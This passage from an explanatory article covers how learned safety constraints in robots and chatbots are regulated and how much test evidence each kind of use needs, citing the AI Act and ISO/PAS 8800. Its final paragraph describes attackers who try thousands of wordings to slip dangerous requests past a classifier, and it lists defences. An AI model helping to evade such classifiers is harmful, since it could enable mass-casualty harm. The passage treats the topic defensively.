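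Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. Manufacturers may use technical standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The objection is fair, though moving machinery is not the main cause of the delay. The same law also postponed the AI Act's direct requirements for AI in other products to 2 August 2028, so machinery will fall behind only if the Commission misses its deadline.

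The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies as one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A learned constraint that keeps a forklift away from people clearly qualifies, but one that only makes the forklift's route more efficient usually would not.

Carmakers have more specific guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles. Conforming to it requires a structured argument that an AI component is safe enough, backed by evidence about the data, design, tests and monitoring in use. The document builds on two older standards, one for malfunctions and one for systems that work as designed but are still unsafe. A false permission in a learned constraint usually falls under the second, because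 no part has broken. Neither ISO/PAS 8800, which is voluntary, nor the AI Act sets a general maximum failure rate. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Manufacturers and assessors therefore still have to decide whether to test on 300 deliveries or 3 million.

### How much evidence each use needs

Whether to trust a learned constraint in use should depend on how bad it would be to wrongly permit an action, whether people could undo the harm, and whether the people who supply the labels can recognise the mistake.

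| Use | What the learned constraint may decide | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Household preferences that are easy to reverse, such as which rooms the robot may enter | Everything | A few dozen corrections from the household and an easy way to change them |
| Minor damage, such as chipped cups | Everything | About 300 varied clean trials, for a rate below 1 in 100 |
| Offensive or biased chatbot replies | Most cases, within a written policy | Labels from the groups affected, separate results for each group, and checks on the trained model |
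| Serious injuries that lay people can recognise, such as a visible burn | Extra prohibitions within a specialist's outer limit | Tens of thousands of varied trials or well-founded tests of each hazard, with instruments to measure harm |
| Dangers that need instruments or training to recognise, such as a harmful drug dose | Extra prohibitions only | Specialists' rules and labels, checked against measurements or patient outcomes |
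| Mass deaths, such as from a nerve agent | Extra prohibitions only | Sustained attempts by specialists to defeat the whole system, with protections that do not depend on the classifier |

Household preferences need little evidence because the family's judgment is the standard. If the parents don't want the robot in their bedroom, that label is correct by definition. Xie and colleagues give a similar example of a restaurant robot, where some diners are comfortable with it a foot or two away and others want more space. A mistake annoys somebody for a moment, and the next correction fixes it. The specialist's outer limit should still apply, because diners who like the robot close still don't want it to hit them.

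People's reactions are a large part of the harm from offensive replies, so lay labels are again good evidence, provided they come from the people affected. An average over all raters could hide a high failure rate for a small group. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100 for each of ten groups, a company would need about 300 trials per group without a failure, or 3,000 in all.

Burns are the hardest case to classify, because lay people recognise some of the danger but can't judge the pan's temperature or the arm's stopping distance. A learned constraint is a useful addition to the specialist's rule here, but the manufacturer should not count agreement with lay judges as evidence that the robot prevents burns.

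For a drug dose, even perfect agreement with lay labels would be no evidence of safety. Specialists' labels are better, but psychiatrists and biologists often disagree with one another, so somebody has to compare their labels with what happened to patients. Without outcome data, the company should let the chatbot answer only where a written medical guideline gives a clear answer.

Ordinary trials are nearly useless for the most dangerous requests because people making such requests choose their words to get past the constraint. Suppose a classifier misses only 1 wording in 10,000, which would be an excellent result in a test with random wordings. An attacker whose program tried 10,000 different wordings would have a 63% chance of getting through, and one success might kill many people. A company can reduce the risk by blocking accounts after repeated attempts, restricting who can use the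 most capable models, and removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model can reveal less when the classifier fails.
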